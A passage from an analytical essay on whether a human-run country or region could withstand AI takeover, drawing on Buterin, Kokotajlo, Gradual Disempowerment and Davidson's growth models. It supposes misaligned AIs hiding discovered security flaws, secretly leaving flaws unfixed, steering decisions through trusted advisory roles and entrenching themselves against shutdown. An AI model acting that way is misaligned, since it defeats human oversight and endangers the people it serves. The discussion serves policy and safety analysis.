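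The fix did not reach everyone, however. Tom's Hardware's *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago* (2026) reports that 73% of PHP installations were running versions without active support. The foundation that maintains PHP had one full-time employee and 14 part-time contractors, and had known about the underlying problem for two years without treating it as urgent. Less than a month after the first fix, the maintainers released another that closed 18 catalogued security holes, some as dangerous as the first two, according to Cybernews' *PHP releases emergency patches for critical remote code execution flaws*.

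The defenders may not have had a complete head start either. Information Age's *Hackers exploit critical PHP flaws in the wild* reports that decoy servers at Amazon recorded attempted attacks about four days before the announcement, so some hackers may already have known about the flaws. Those hackers were people with ordinary resources. An AI well ahead of all others could have found the flaws, told nobody and used them when it was ready.

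The two separate discoveries suggest how a region might guard against this. Calif used OpenAI's models, Wiz used the in-house models of its owner, Google, and both found the same flaws at about the same time. When several parties have AIs of similar strength, a flaw one of them finds is unlikely to stay secret for long, unless all the AIs that find it don't report it. A region whose own AI is too weak to find such flaws has to rely on others to report them.

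Buterin's prediction applies to a time after developers have fixed the old bugs, but a region might have to defend itself long before then. In August 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic supported a letter describing a "defenders' window" in which AI was giving people new ways to fix weaknesses that had built up over years (Insurance Journal, *OpenAI, Anthropic Urge Cyber Defense Action as AI Models Improve*, 2026). The letter also predicted that AI attacks would become more frequent and more complex within months.

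### Weaknesses in the mathematics of encryption

In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI said that researchers at each company had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models (Anthropic, 2026). The companies told the US government and kept the details and methods secret. They said there was no immediate threat to the public.

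These weaknesses are in the mathematics, whereas PHP's were programming mistakes, and they expose a gap in Buterin's argument. Formal verification can prove that a program carries out an encryption method correctly, but most such methods also rely on an unproved assumption that some mathematical problem is too hard for an attacker to solve. If an AI finds an easier way to solve it, even a flawless program that uses the method is no longer secure. Neither company has named the methods affected. If they include those that computers use to check who sent a software update, an attacker might be able to send fake updates that look genuine.

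The replacements are newer "post-quantum" standards, which mathematicians designed to withstand future quantum computers. They rely on different mathematics and do not share the weaknesses. But AI is testing that kind of mathematics too. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses* describes how researchers used an earlier Claude model to significantly weaken HAWK, a post-quantum method for digital signatures that no working system depended on. On 30 November, Anthropic published a theoretical quantum attack on the mathematics behind two of the American standards. MeriTalk's *NSA Urges Immediate Post-Quantum Acceleration for National Security Systems* reports that experts consider this attack far short of breaking either standard as people use it today.

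A region may therefore have to replace its encryption more than once, and the first replacement is already slow. Anthropic and OpenAI moved their own switch up from several years away to the first half of 2027. Britain aims to switch its most important services by 2031 and the rest by 2035, according to CNA's *Britain urges firms to take action on AI encryption threat*, although 70% of the country's internet traffic already has post-quantum protection. Yet *Cyber chief*, from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, predicts AI-powered attacks on the country's critical infrastructure within two years. The US National Security Agency also warned that some equipment may be difficult or impossible to update after purchase, so a government might have to replace the hardware.

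Buterin's supporters can fairly call this a success. Defenders found the weaknesses before any known attack and had alternatives ready. Two companies of similar strength also made the discovery separately. The joint statement cites the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries.

Kokotajlo's side can point to how few people knew about the discovery. *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) reports that Britain learned of it from its American partner through classified channels. A country without such a partner found out in December that some widely used encryption was weak, but not which methods were affected or how badly. It could not easily repeat the work, because the companies had not released the models and were adding safeguards to stop their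 commercial ones from helping to develop such attacks. Those safeguards are sensible, but they mean other countries must rely on two companies and one government to warn them.

### What a region would need to defend itself

To stay under human control, a region would above all need a trustworthy AI nearly as strong as the strongest one outside. If its AI were trustworthy but much weaker, an attacker would find flaws that the region's AI could not. A strong but secretly misaligned AI would be worse, since it might leave those flaws unfixed on purpose.

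The region would also need a way to tell whether its AI was aligned. Eli Lifland suggested in the discussion that the ability to check whether an AI is aligned may matter more in 2028 than the ability to build an aligned one. Misaligned AIs would have to stop people from learning how AIs check each other. He thought superintelligences could probably do this, but AIs only somewhat better than people might find it hard. So a region has a better chance of choosing well if it tests its AI early, while human experts can still follow most of what it does.

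Buterin wants powerful AI to spread widely so that no single developer gets too far ahead, and he worries that opposition to open models could make the world less safe. Kokotajlo agrees with him on this. They also agree that building one dominant AI and hoping it is aligned should not be the only plan. However, attackers can download open models too, and another commenter, Yonathan Arbel, noted that people had already stripped the safety training from many of them. Buterin would not speed up the most advanced AI just because its developer planned to release it openly. He favours slowing progress towards superintelligence, probably through a treaty on the most advanced computer hardware.

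Even a region with a good AI might be unable to protect itself by defence alone. Buterin would rather "armor the sheep" than hunt down all the wolves, because then the world's defences would not depend on one power watching everybody. Kokotajlo replied that societies deal with murder mostly by catching murderers, since giving everyone body armour is not feasible. He thinks superintelligence is similar and that the most powerful AIs have to be aligned. A small region surrounded by AI-controlled territory cannot hunt down dangerous AIs beyond its borders. If Kokotajlo is right, its safety depends on what other people did before it was surrounded.

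A defended region might do better as one of several. If the regions used different equipment and software, an AI would have to prepare a separate attack on each, and the survivors of the first attack could warn the rest. They could also share the cost of training an AI and building an army, which few countries could afford alone. But if they all adopted the same trusted AI, a single hidden flaw could leave all of them open to defeat.

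Kokotajlo challenged Buterin to write his own version of *AI 2027* in which the defences work, and predicted that Buterin would struggle with the timing. Nobody in the scenario can build tools good enough to resist the leading AI's persuasion until 2028, and by then that AI may already be undermining anyone who tries. But a government could start now on better ventilation, local control of the police and new encryption, since none of these depends on such tools.

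## A country or institution that keeps humans in charge while others hand over to AI

A region that could repel every attack might still lose control from within, if its companies, officials and voters handed their decisions to AI one by one. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that this could permanently end human influence, and perhaps human life, without any AI rebelling. This way of losing control seems the most likely to vary from place to place, because countries adopt AI at different speeds and a government could refuse to hand over decisions.

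### Why governments and markets serve people

People steer their societies partly by voting, striking and choosing what to buy. Kulveit and colleagues think people may get more of their influence, less visibly, from the fact that economies, governments and cultures cannot work without them.

For over a century, about 60% of US national output has gone to pay for labour, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy. Companies pay people to work, and those people buy what they want, so companies make what people want. A company that replaces its staff with AI saves money. But if nearly every company does so, most people lose their wages, and businesses have less reason to produce what those people need.

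Governments need people as taxpayers, soldiers and officials. Even a dictator needs police who will follow orders. Police may refuse to shoot at a crowd that includes their relatives, but robots probably wouldn't. Kulveit and colleagues compare a government funded by AI profits to a "rentier state", which is funded by oil or similar income and can therefore neglect its citizens. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) draws the same comparison, but wrongly claims that most people in Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. Norway, an exception, was a stable democracy before it found oil and has remained one. A country whose institutions are strong before the AI money arrives may also do better than the comparison suggests.

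Culture has had a similar safeguard, because a community that adopted a ruinous ideology tended to fail, and the ideology failed with it. If AIs write, recommend and read most of what circulates, an idea could spread widely even if it harmed the people who believed it.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two degrees of human disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people are comfortable and perhaps richer than ever but no longer decide where society is going. In absolute disempowerment, AI-run businesses outbid people for land, energy and raw materials until many cannot afford necessities.

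In *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz cites an estimate by the writer Benjamin Todd that the gradual loss of human control to AI might take five to ten years. At that pace, a country might have only a couple of elections in which to decide whether to keep humans in charge.

### Whether people with obedient AIs could lose power

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, doubts that humans would lose power in this way if developers could cheaply make AIs do what their users want. A shareholder or minister could ask an AI whether a reform would leave them powerless, and reject it if the answer was yes. They would do this out of ordinary selfishness, so rivals would not need to reach any agreement. Greenblatt worries more that a few people would use AI to take power from everyone else, in which case countries would still be under human control.

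Defenders of the paper replied that a company that spends a week on a careful human decision will lose to a competitor whose AI simulates the whole meeting in seconds. Greenblatt answered that owners could let AI make the business decisions and still choose how to spend the profits. This seems right as long as courts and police enforce the owners' claims, which depends on who controls the state.

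The economist Tyler Cowen also criticised the paper. Mowshowitz says that Cowen assumes every AI will have a human owner who controls it, but that many owners will let their AIs act on their own because that works better. *How to Count AIs* (2026) instead offers the reassurance that humans will keep the power to vote and to regulate AI. Humans will probably keep these powers in law, but a vote changes little if the officials who carry out the result are AIs that take their instructions from someone else.

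GideonF, who doubted that the misaligned AIs of *AI 2027* would stay allied, has since tried to answer critics like Greenblatt. GideonF (2025), in *The many paths to permanent disempowerment even with shutdownable AIs*, supposes that developers know how to build powerful AIs that switch off when asked. The draft describes eight ways in which people could still lose power for good:

- A few people who hold the switches could use their AIs to rule indefinitely.
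- Owners could give up their switches, perhaps because they love their AIs or fear that hackers will turn them off.
- A developer under pressure could still build an AI that seeks power.
- Laws could give AIs a right not to be shut down.
- A culture made mostly by AIs could persuade people that AIs should rule.
- Hospitals and food supplies could depend on AI so heavily that nobody dares switch it off.
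- Organisations that ever overrule their AIs could lose out to those that never do.
- Everyone could prefer that their rivals switch off first.

The first of these is a human dictatorship, so it supports Greenblatt's worry more than it answers his objection. The last three are more troubling because they could happen without anyone acting maliciously or any AI malfunctioning. A country that never came to depend on AI would avoid having an off switch that nobody dares to use, but it would still face competitors abroad.

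In a reply to GideonF, David Manheim asked what control people have now, since a majority of citizens in a democracy cannot reliably make a company turn off a data centre, let alone quickly. Another commenter, Vladimir Nesov, asked why humanity must steer all of civilisation to count as empowered. A smaller human civilisation with plenty of resources might run its own affairs while AIs ran everything else. This would be a pocket of human control, and the paper's reasoning gives a way to test whether one could last.

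### One country that refuses

Imagine a prosperous democracy of ten million people. It lets its citizens use AI to translate letters and read X-rays, but the law requires humans to hold public office, manage companies and command the army. Its neighbours have no such law, and none of them plans to attack it.

The army is the first to feel pressure to hand over to AI. Kulveit and colleagues expect countries that rely on humans for defence to fall behind those that give AI more power, and *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) notes that refusing a better system may look irresponsible. Human officers cannot direct the defence against a thousand drones quickly enough, so parliament makes an exception for air defence, and a year later it makes another for computer networks. Each exception is sensible, but after ten the generals may have little left to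 command. The country could instead rely on an ally with an automated army for protection, but then its independence would depend on the people or AI systems that make the ally's decisions.

A country whose workers are worse than AI at making everything can still gain from trade, because of what economists call comparative advantage. Suppose its workers need 10 hours to make a tonne of cheese and 20 to make a machine, while AI-run factories abroad make either in one hour. In the time it takes to make a tonne of cheese, the country could make half a machine and the factories could make a whole one. If the country sells the factories a tonne of cheese for three quarters of a machine, both gain.

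However, trade does not guarantee that the country stays rich. The theory implies only that the country is no worse off with trade than without it, and that could still leave it much poorer than before. Shipping and paperwork costs can also cancel out the gain. Suppose exporters pay 30% of the country's taxes and then lose half their business. If their tax bills fall in proportion, the government loses 15% of its tax revenue at a time when the army is asking for more money.

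The government might cover the gap by selling copper, electricity or data centre sites to its neighbours. This would pay for schools and hospitals, but a government that lives on payments from foreign AI companies has become a rentier state, even if humans still run every ministry. If it keeps to ordinary taxes, it will be poorer but will still need its citizens. By the paper's reasoning, that need is much of what makes governments serve people, so relying on taxes may be safer.

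Citizens of such a country still watch foreign films, argue with foreign chatbots and perhaps fall in love with them. A small language used to give some protection against imported culture, but AI can translate and write in any common language. *Memetic Capture* (2026) argues that disempowerment begins with culture, because people's values shape how they vote, and their votes shape the rules for AI. Even if humans held every office, they could repeal the law that keeps humans in charge because voters who had grown up with AI companions found it embarrassing.

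Some people would leave, because an ambitious engineer or surgeon could do far more across the border. About 2.7 million people, roughly one in seven, moved from East to West Germany between 1949 and 1961. Many were young and well educated, and East Germany stopped them only by building a wall, which a democracy could hardly do. But people would also arrive, since anyone abroad who disliked living under AI would have a reason to come. The population might end up less skilled but more committed to keeping humans in charge.

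### Whether the loss crosses borders

Kulveit and colleagues doubt that a healthy government could protect people from an economy that no longer needs them, or that voters could rein in a government that had stopped responding to them. They argue that power in one system can be used to influence the others. Tobacco companies, for example, used their profits for decades to shape laws and public attitudes. As AI makes some companies richer, they can lobby for rules that let them replace more people.

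Government measures to protect people from the effects of AI can also weaken people's control over the government. If a government taxes AI profits and pays everyone an income, people depend on the government instead of employers, while the government no longer depends on them. If it censors harmful AI-made culture, it gains power over what citizens may read.

These arguments concern systems inside one society, but money and ideas also cross borders. Foreign companies can fund politicians and buy newspapers. In the imagined country, lost exports shrink the budget and so weaken the army, which makes the next exception for AI harder to refuse. The government could block foreign media and limit foreign ownership, but then it would be deciding what people may read, which is the danger Kulveit and colleagues warn about.

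*Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) states the strongest version of this view, that no state can keep out the effects of autonomous AI, any more than it can keep out a market crash or polluted air. But the comparison to a market crash holds only for states that belong to the global economy. North Korea had little to lose in the crash of 2008. It shows that a government can cut off foreign money and culture for decades, though its people may be much poorer and less free as a result.

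Disempowerment probably spreads across borders, but much less reliably than the effects of a flaw in software that everyone has installed. Each step requires somebody inside the country to accept foreign money, watch a foreign film or vote for an exception to the rules that keep humans in charge. A determined population could refuse for a long time, but it would give up more each year by doing so.

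### Companies go bankrupt, but countries rarely do

*Gradual Disempowerment* calls the loss of influence "global and permanent", but it says little about what would happen to countries that kept humans in charge. Kulveit and colleagues write that if some countries forgo the benefits of AI to protect their people, the strongest economies may end up where people have the least power. This is a warning that rules work badly unless most countries adopt them, but it also describes a world in which weaker countries are still under human control.

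In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) criticises the paper for assuming that AI will spread in much the same way everywhere. The European Union has strong traditions of workers' rights and social insurance, China's Communist Party can restrain companies directly, and the United States leaves more to business. Jedlička expects each to follow its own path. He also thinks the paper treats people as onlookers. English textile workers smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers attacked threshing machines two decades later. The people who lose their jobs to AI will include professionals who are better able to organise.

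The machine-breakers lost, and Jedlička acknowledges that the direct impact of such revolts was short-lived. Another of his examples shows that local differences can last for decades and then disappear after a war. American railways once used more than twenty incompatible track widths, and he credits the Union's victory in the Civil War with hastening the move to one standard.

The case against holdouts is that competition selects against them. Kulveit and colleagues expect that people who resist handing over to AI will eventually lose their places to people who do not. They cite a study of competition between states by MacInnes and colleagues, who argue that "what is effective becomes mandatory whether or not it is good for people". *Short-Term Gain, Long-Term Fragility* (2026) adds that rivalry between countries makes caution look like weakness. Mowshowitz asks how people who could not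 agree to pause AI development would ever agree to stop using AI.

This argument is much stronger for companies than for countries. A company that keeps expensive human staff can lose its customers to a competitor and go bankrupt within a year. A country that falls behind usually just becomes poorer. Costa Rica abolished its army in 1948 and is still independent. Since 1945, conquerors have rarely absorbed an entire recognised country, and when Iraq annexed Kuwait in 1990, a coalition drove it out within seven months. If competition only makes a holdout poorer, the holdout could survive for generations.

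Weak countries have survived partly because conquering them was difficult and risky. An invader had to risk its own soldiers, govern a hostile population and face the anger of other powerful states. Robot armies would put fewer soldiers at risk and make a hostile population easier to govern. How other powerful states would react depends on what they want after AI has taken over their decisions. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* warns that a state with a decisive lead in superintelligence could replace today's system of independent countries with a hierarchy. A country still run by humans might keep its flag and elections but need the dominant state's permission for every important decision.

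A country also cannot assume that it will be able to change its mind later. *AI Sovereignty* (2026), which models how countries compete over AI, notes that once an arms race begins, a rival may try to stop a country from improving its position. A government that waited ten years before trying to catch up might find nobody willing to sell it the chips.

A holdout's prospects therefore depend heavily on how much stronger its neighbours become. In the early years, when they are richer but not overwhelmingly so, the greatest danger probably comes from the holdout's own voters and exporters, while later it is more likely to come from the neighbours.

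### Keeping one decision for humans

A country that could not keep AI out might still reserve a few functions for people. American screenwriters did this on a smaller scale in 2023, when they went on strike and won limits on studios' use of AI. The strike worked because the studios still needed the writers, and a strike by people whom nobody needs would achieve very little.

Governments have shown the most interest in keeping the use of force under human control. At a meeting in Lima on 16 November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed the need "to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024). An American official said in a briefing archived by the American Presidency Project that the two countries had never made this statement before. BusinessLIVE's *Humans, not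 AI, should control nuclear arms, Biden and Xi agree* (2024) reports that China's official summary made the same point, but it was unclear whether further talks or action would follow.

Nuclear retaliation is one of the easier decisions to reserve for humans, because delay does relatively little harm. A country with missiles hidden in submarines can still retaliate hours after an attack, so its leader has time to think, whereas shooting down a drone allows no such delay. If AI could find the submarines, leaders would feel pressure to launch sooner, and the case for letting a machine decide would strengthen.

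The promise also does not mention the satellites, radar and advisers that a president relies on to know whether an attack is under way. If AI runs the warning systems and writes the briefing, it can largely determine the decision to launch even though a human gives the order. *AI 2027* describes this kind of control, in which officials keep giving orders after the AI adviser they trust has taken charge. Each government also has to believe that the other is keeping its word, but the statement included no inspections. Russia, which had about as many deployed warheads as the United States, was not part of it.

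Two years later, Donald Trump and Xi went further, at least in words. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports that the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said after their meeting in Shenzhen in November 2026 that no major military operation should begin without a human being involved. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that neither government has explained how anyone would check this, and that they still have to decide which operations count as major and how much a human must do. An officer who approved a thousand AI-written plans in an afternoon would arguably meet the requirement as Bessent described it.

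During the same trip, Trump and Xi signed a "peace declaration" with Vladimir Putin that promised dialogue on nuclear risks but set no date for it. Putin said nobody would be forced to comply with the declaration, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

These promises are weak, but they could matter to a pocket of human control. People who really commanded a nuclear arsenal would have a way to hurt an AI that attacked them, which most human-run countries would lack. They would need warning systems and communications that no outside AI could corrupt, and engineers who could maintain the weapons without its help. Keeping all of this in human hands would be much harder than reserving only the final decision for humans.

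### The Amish

The Amish are the most encouraging example of people who limit technology while everyone around them adopts it. About 400,000 of them live in the United States and Canada. Their church districts, each with a few dozen families, decide which inventions to allow by considering how each would affect the community. Most districts forbid owning a car but let members hire a driver, and many refuse electricity from the public grid but accept batteries or diesel engines.

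The Amish population doubles roughly every 20 years because families are large and most of their children choose to join the church, even though the logic of competition suggests the Amish should have disappeared long ago. People who dislike the rules can leave, so those who stay tend to support the rules. The success of the Amish also shows that a group can fall a century behind its neighbours in technology and still live well, provided the neighbours leave it alone.

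The Amish depend heavily on the society around them. They are pacifists, so other Americans do the fighting that protects them. They sell furniture, milk and vegetables to outsiders, and go to modern hospitals when they are seriously ill. The government exempts many of them from the national pension scheme, and in 1972 the Supreme Court allowed Amish parents to take their children out of school after the eighth grade. They have to buy farmland at market prices, which have already pushed many Amish men into carpentry and other trades. If AI companies began bidding for the same fields, the Amish would find it hard to maintain a way of life that depends on cheap land.

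The Amish also do not fully govern themselves. They run their churches and most of their schools, but they live under American law, and Congress or the courts could withdraw their exemptions. They keep these exemptions because they are few, peaceful and useful to their neighbours, and because American law protects religious freedom and many voters care about it. All of these reasons depend on other people's decisions.

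A human-run country that followed the example of the Amish would also need a protector. A friendly nuclear-armed country under human control could protect it, as the United States protects the Amish, for as long as that country could resist the AIs elsewhere. If every strong country had handed its decisions to AI, the protector would be an AI, and the human-run country would govern itself only as long as that AI allowed it.

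## A human-run region whose rivals grow much faster

The Amish fell behind their neighbours slowly, because income per person in the United States has grown by only about 2% a year since 1870. A human-run region might fall just as far behind AI-run neighbours within a decade, so even if it survived the first years of a takeover, it could later be hopelessly outmatched.

In *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (Forethought, 2025), Tom Davidson asks whether the country that leads in AI could come to produce over 99% of the world's output without attacking anyone. He considers countries such as the United States and China, not AI takeover, and sets aside the possibility that others would go to war to stop the leader. Applying his analysis to an AI-run bloc and a human-run region extends it beyond the case he studied, and the differences between the two cases mostly hurt the humans.

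### How a lead can widen by itself

In recent history, economies have grown roughly exponentially, meaning output rises by about the same percentage each year. Countries have doubled their output about every 30 years. If two countries grow at the same rate, the ratio of their outputs stays the same.

Davidson thinks this could change once AI and robots can do both mental and physical work. A country could then spend its output on making more workers, who would produce more output, which would pay for still more workers. The growth rate itself would keep rising, so growth would be faster than exponential. He illustrates this with the equation:

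Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t)

Here Y₀ is a country's starting output, t is time, and k measures how strongly output feeds back into growth. The growth rate at any moment is k times current output, so an economy twice as large grows twice as fast. Suppose an AI-run bloc starts with an output of 60 and a human-run region starts with 40. They have the same technology and do not trade with each other.

| kt | AI-run bloc | Human-run region | AI-run share |
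|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 40 | 60% |
| 0.01 | 150 | 67 | 69% |
| 0.015 | 600 | 100 | 86% |
| 0.0165 | 6,000 | 118 | 98% |

By the last row, the region's output has almost tripled, so its people could be much richer, but its share of the total has fallen from 40% to 2%. Shortly afterwards, the equation gives the AI-run bloc infinite output. That is impossible, so the equation can only describe growth before land, energy or the limits of technology slow it down.

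The same thing happens if one economy stays a fixed number of years behind another. At 3% growth, a country whose output is 50% larger than its rival's is about 14 years ahead. If it is still 14 years ahead when economies double every two years, it is seven doublings ahead and has 128 times its rival's output. The economics blog ChatGDP compares this to cyclists going downhill, who stay the same number of seconds apart while the distance between them grows.

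Humans would have the advantage if they started with the larger share and equally good technology. But suppose the human-run regions start with an output of 60 and the AI-run bloc with 40, and k is half as large for the humans because they will not let AI run their factories. The AI-run bloc then grows faster from the first day. It catches up when both have an output of 120, and when it reaches 1,000 the humans have only about 214. The humans' head start would therefore only delay the point at which the AI-run bloc overtakes them.

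### Trade and missing suppliers

Countries that trade freely grow more like a single economy. The United States produces about a quarter of the world's output, and if it cut itself off, the other countries could trade with each other and outgrow it. Davidson answers that a country or bloc could still outgrow the rest if it first reached more than half of world output. The United States and its allies together already produce more than that. Britain's share rose from about 1% to 8% between 1500 and 1900, and Davidson calculates that a similar eightfold rise in output relative to the rest of the world would take the United States alone to about 70%. The comparison is loose, since Britain took four centuries and started from almost nothing.

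This is a strong reason for human-run regions to stay in one trading bloc. Ten regions with 6% of world output each would be small economies on their own, but together they would have 60%. An AI might try to break up the bloc by offering one member better terms than its human partners could.

An AI might also start with far less than half and grow past everyone else. Davidson considers whether a single company could do this. The world has roughly $400 trillion of factories, machines and other productive capital. A company with $1 trillion of it would have $512 trillion after nine doublings, or nine months if its capital doubled every month. Davidson would bet against such speed right after AI reaches human level, when he expects capital to double about once a year. He later decided that the company's AI might by then be well beyond human level, which made the idea more plausible to him. At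 one doubling a year, other countries would have nine years to grow, copy the company's machines or intervene.

A leader might also be unable to do without its suppliers, because no country makes everything it needs. Making advanced chips, for example, requires machines from the Dutch company ASML, and a country that lost access to those machines would have to rediscover much of what ASML knows. Davidson accepts that cutting off trade would be expensive. But if the loss of trade reduced every country's output to a third, a leader with more than half of the total would still have more than half. The leader could also withdraw from trade gradually, or use the threat of withdrawal to negotiate a deal that kept it ahead. If its economy was doubling every year or faster, it would soon recover what it had lost.

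A small region would find such a break much harder because it would start with fewer industries. The exception is a region that makes something the AI cannot yet replace, such as ASML's machines. The AI would then have a reason to keep trading until it could build its own, but also a reason to seize the factory if it could do so without wrecking the machines or losing the people who understood them.

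### Whether the region could copy its rivals

Davidson is most convinced by the objection that countries behind the leader can copy its inventions. Japan and China grew much faster than the United States for decades by adopting existing technology. The Chinese company DeepSeek built its R1 model by copying and improving on American training methods. A rival can learn from a published result, train its own AI on a foreign model's answers, or take a robot apart.

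Davidson concludes that the leading country could probably outgrow the rest of the world, but only if it made a large, coordinated effort to stop its technology from spreading. American companies would compete to sell AI abroad, and their systems might teach German workers to build robots in German factories, so the US government would have to forbid many profitable sales. He thinks such an effort is most likely if America and its allies try to outgrow authoritarian countries, or if a small group seizes power and uses obedient AIs to run the government.

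An AI in charge of a whole bloc would resemble that small group. It would have no companies lobbying for export licences and no voters who wanted cheaper goods, so it could keep its best technology at home much more easily than the United States could. Spying on it would also be harder once no humans worked on the secrets.

Copying also has to be fast. Suppose human engineers need a year to understand a foreign machine and build their own. Their copy will be current for nine years if the foreign design lasts ten, but twelve generations out of date when they finish it if a better design appears every month. They could keep up if they had AI nearly as good as their rival's, because it would speed up copying as well as invention. Diffusion therefore helps a human-run region only if the region can use advanced AI without losing control of it.

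Copying is slow even when nobody tries to prevent it. According to the blog ChatGDP, income per person in Mali was about a fifth of Britain's in 1800 and is about a twenty-fifth today, although the benefits of the Industrial Revolution eventually reached both countries. The blog expects poorer countries to automate late, partly because robots are expensive and these countries pay more to borrow. Their wages are also lower. A robot that costs $50,000 a year saves money in Seattle, where it replaces a worker who costs $65,000, but not in Malawi's capital, where the worker costs $2,000. The robot also needs reliable electricity and people who can reorganise a factory around it.

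In ChatGDP's model, these disadvantages add up to a delay:

delay = time for machine costs to halve × log₂(cost disadvantage)

If machine costs halve every three years and automation is ten times less favourable in a poor country than in a rich one, the poor country automates about ten years later. In the blog's central case, leading economies take 15 years to automate and end up growing at about 18% a year. A ten-year delay then leaves average incomes in developing countries at about a fifth of what they would otherwise have been. A wealthy human-run region would not face all of these obstacles, but a law that kept AI out of management would also delay automation.

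### Whether the leaders would fear each other

Countries might hesitate to outgrow others because their partners could later outgrow them. Davidson imagines 100 people with equal shares of world output. If 51 of them form a trading bloc and leave the other 49 behind, 26 of the 51 can then do the same to the remaining 25. People who foresaw this might prefer a rule that nobody outgrows anybody.

Davidson doubts that this fear would stop everyone. Some people would take the risk, as coup plotters do, and AI might help a bloc's members make promises they could not break. He is more persuaded that a shared ideology could hold a bloc together, or that the bloc could be a single country whose government would prevent a split.

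A bloc run by copies of one AI would have little reason for this fear. Several AIs with different goals would have more reason for it, and they might leave a human-run region between them as a buffer, as Britain and France did with Siam. The region could not count on this protection for long if the strongest AI was also outgrowing the other AIs.

### Economists who doubt the acceleration

This matters much less if growth never speeds up, and most economists do not expect a large acceleration. American growth stayed near 2% through electrification, antibiotics, computers and the internet, according to Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), a summary of work by the economist Charles Jones. A desktop computer has roughly 100 million times the computing power of the best machines of the early 1970s, but its user is not 100 million times more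 productive. In one of Jones's illustrative calculations, replacing all mental labour with AI raises total output by only 19%.

Jones's explanation is that production has "weak links". A factory with unlimited designs but only one truck can deliver only as much as the truck can carry. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, modelled an economy in which every task is essential, so any of them can be a weak link. In the model, if AI continues the historical pattern of automation, annual growth reaches only 2.5% by 2075. If the whole economy instead automates as quickly as the computer industry has, growth explodes, but not until around 2060, when machines take over the last tasks in which people were limiting growth.

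The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* reports a survey of 69 economists, whose median forecast for long-run American growth was 2.5% a year. They gave a 14% chance to a scenario in which, by 2030, AI runs companies as well as a good chief executive and robots do nearly all industrial tasks faster than people. Even in that scenario, their median forecast was 3.5%. The survey closed in February 2026, so the forecasts don't reflect most of that year's progress in AI.

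Other models allow much faster growth. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) describes an extreme case in which AI does almost half of today's mental work by 2030 and the American economy grows by 15% a year. The paper attaches no probability to this case, and its model leaves out advances in robotics. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) simulates an economy that fully automates software research and 5% of research in other fields, and finds that growth becomes explosive within six years.

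These forecasts imply very different outcomes for a region growing at 2% a year. Over 20 years, it would lose about a quarter of its size relative to a neighbour growing at 3.5%, and about nine tenths relative to one growing at 15%.

Much of the disagreement is about how long humans remain necessary. Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, conclude that growth would rise dramatically if machines could produce everything, including more machines. An AI that has taken over a territory and no longer needs its people has, almost by definition, automated the essential tasks there. Economists' main reason for expecting slow growth, that some essential tasks still require people, would no longer apply, although the AI would still need minerals, energy and time to build things. If it still needed human workers, it would grow more slowly.

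Weak links could also make the region more fragile. Jones (2026) points out in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that when every task is essential, damage to one can be very costly. A hostile AI could therefore do great harm to a region's economy by attacking only its payment system or its one large port.

### Resources that nobody owns yet

A leader could also pull ahead by taking resources that nobody is using. Davidson mentions the high seas, but the largest unused resources are in space. An economy that could collect all of the sun's energy would have more than a billion times as much as reaches Earth.

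Davidson is unsure whether a country with 60% of world output could take more than 60% of these resources. Other countries might see what was coming and claim their share, or the first to arrive might be able to take nearly everything. Even if each country's share matched its output, it would matter a great deal when the resources were claimed. A leader that stayed on Earth would eventually run out of things to invent, and slower countries could catch up. But if it claimed 90% of the solar system while it was ahead, the other countries would have only a tenth of the energy even if they later learned everything it knew.

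This undermines the hope that a human-run region could simply wait. By the time its people built rockets as good as the AI's, the AI might already have covered the best sites with machines. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 forbids countries from claiming territory in space, but the region could not enforce it.

The AI would need the region's land less once most of its industry was in space, which might make an attack less likely. But it would probably have to build a great deal on Earth first, and the region would have to survive that period.

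### Countries without the best AI

Even if humans stay in control of AI, many countries may face a milder version of this problem. In *Beware the Permanent Periphery* (2026), the policy writer Anton Leicht considers the 193 countries that have no company developing the most advanced AI. He expects many of them to become richer and healthier while losing their influence over world affairs. Japanese machines and Milanese suits would still sell abroad, but the income from them would buy a shrinking share of what the leading economies made.

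Leicht points out that these countries can easily lose access to the best models. When Anthropic gave a small group early access to Claude Mythos 5 in April 2026, the group included no foreign companies or governments, and the US government objected when Anthropic wanted to expand it. The government later used export controls in a dispute with the company, which effectively cut off worldwide access to another model, Claude Fable 5. A two-month delay could matter a great deal when one country's AI is attacking another's computers, even if it may not matter much to a company writing reports.

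Economists surveyed by the *Financial Times* were more hopeful, according to a Taiwanese news report, 聯合新聞網's *金融時報調查：未來10年AI帶動全球經濟 不致造成大規模失業*. Of the 94 economists, 54% expected AI to raise growth markedly in many or nearly all G20 countries over the next decade. Several noted that countries can gain by using AI that others develop. This is compatible with Leicht's argument, because those other countries could still gain much more.

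Leicht thinks countries would make their position worse by shutting out foreign AI. Local companies would have to use weaker AI, so their products would become less competitive and they would need protection too. The government would have to shield more and more of the economy. South Korea and Taiwan protected their industries for a while and then returned to world markets, but they were growing faster than the countries around them. A region that closed its borders while the world outside sped up would find it harder each year to return.

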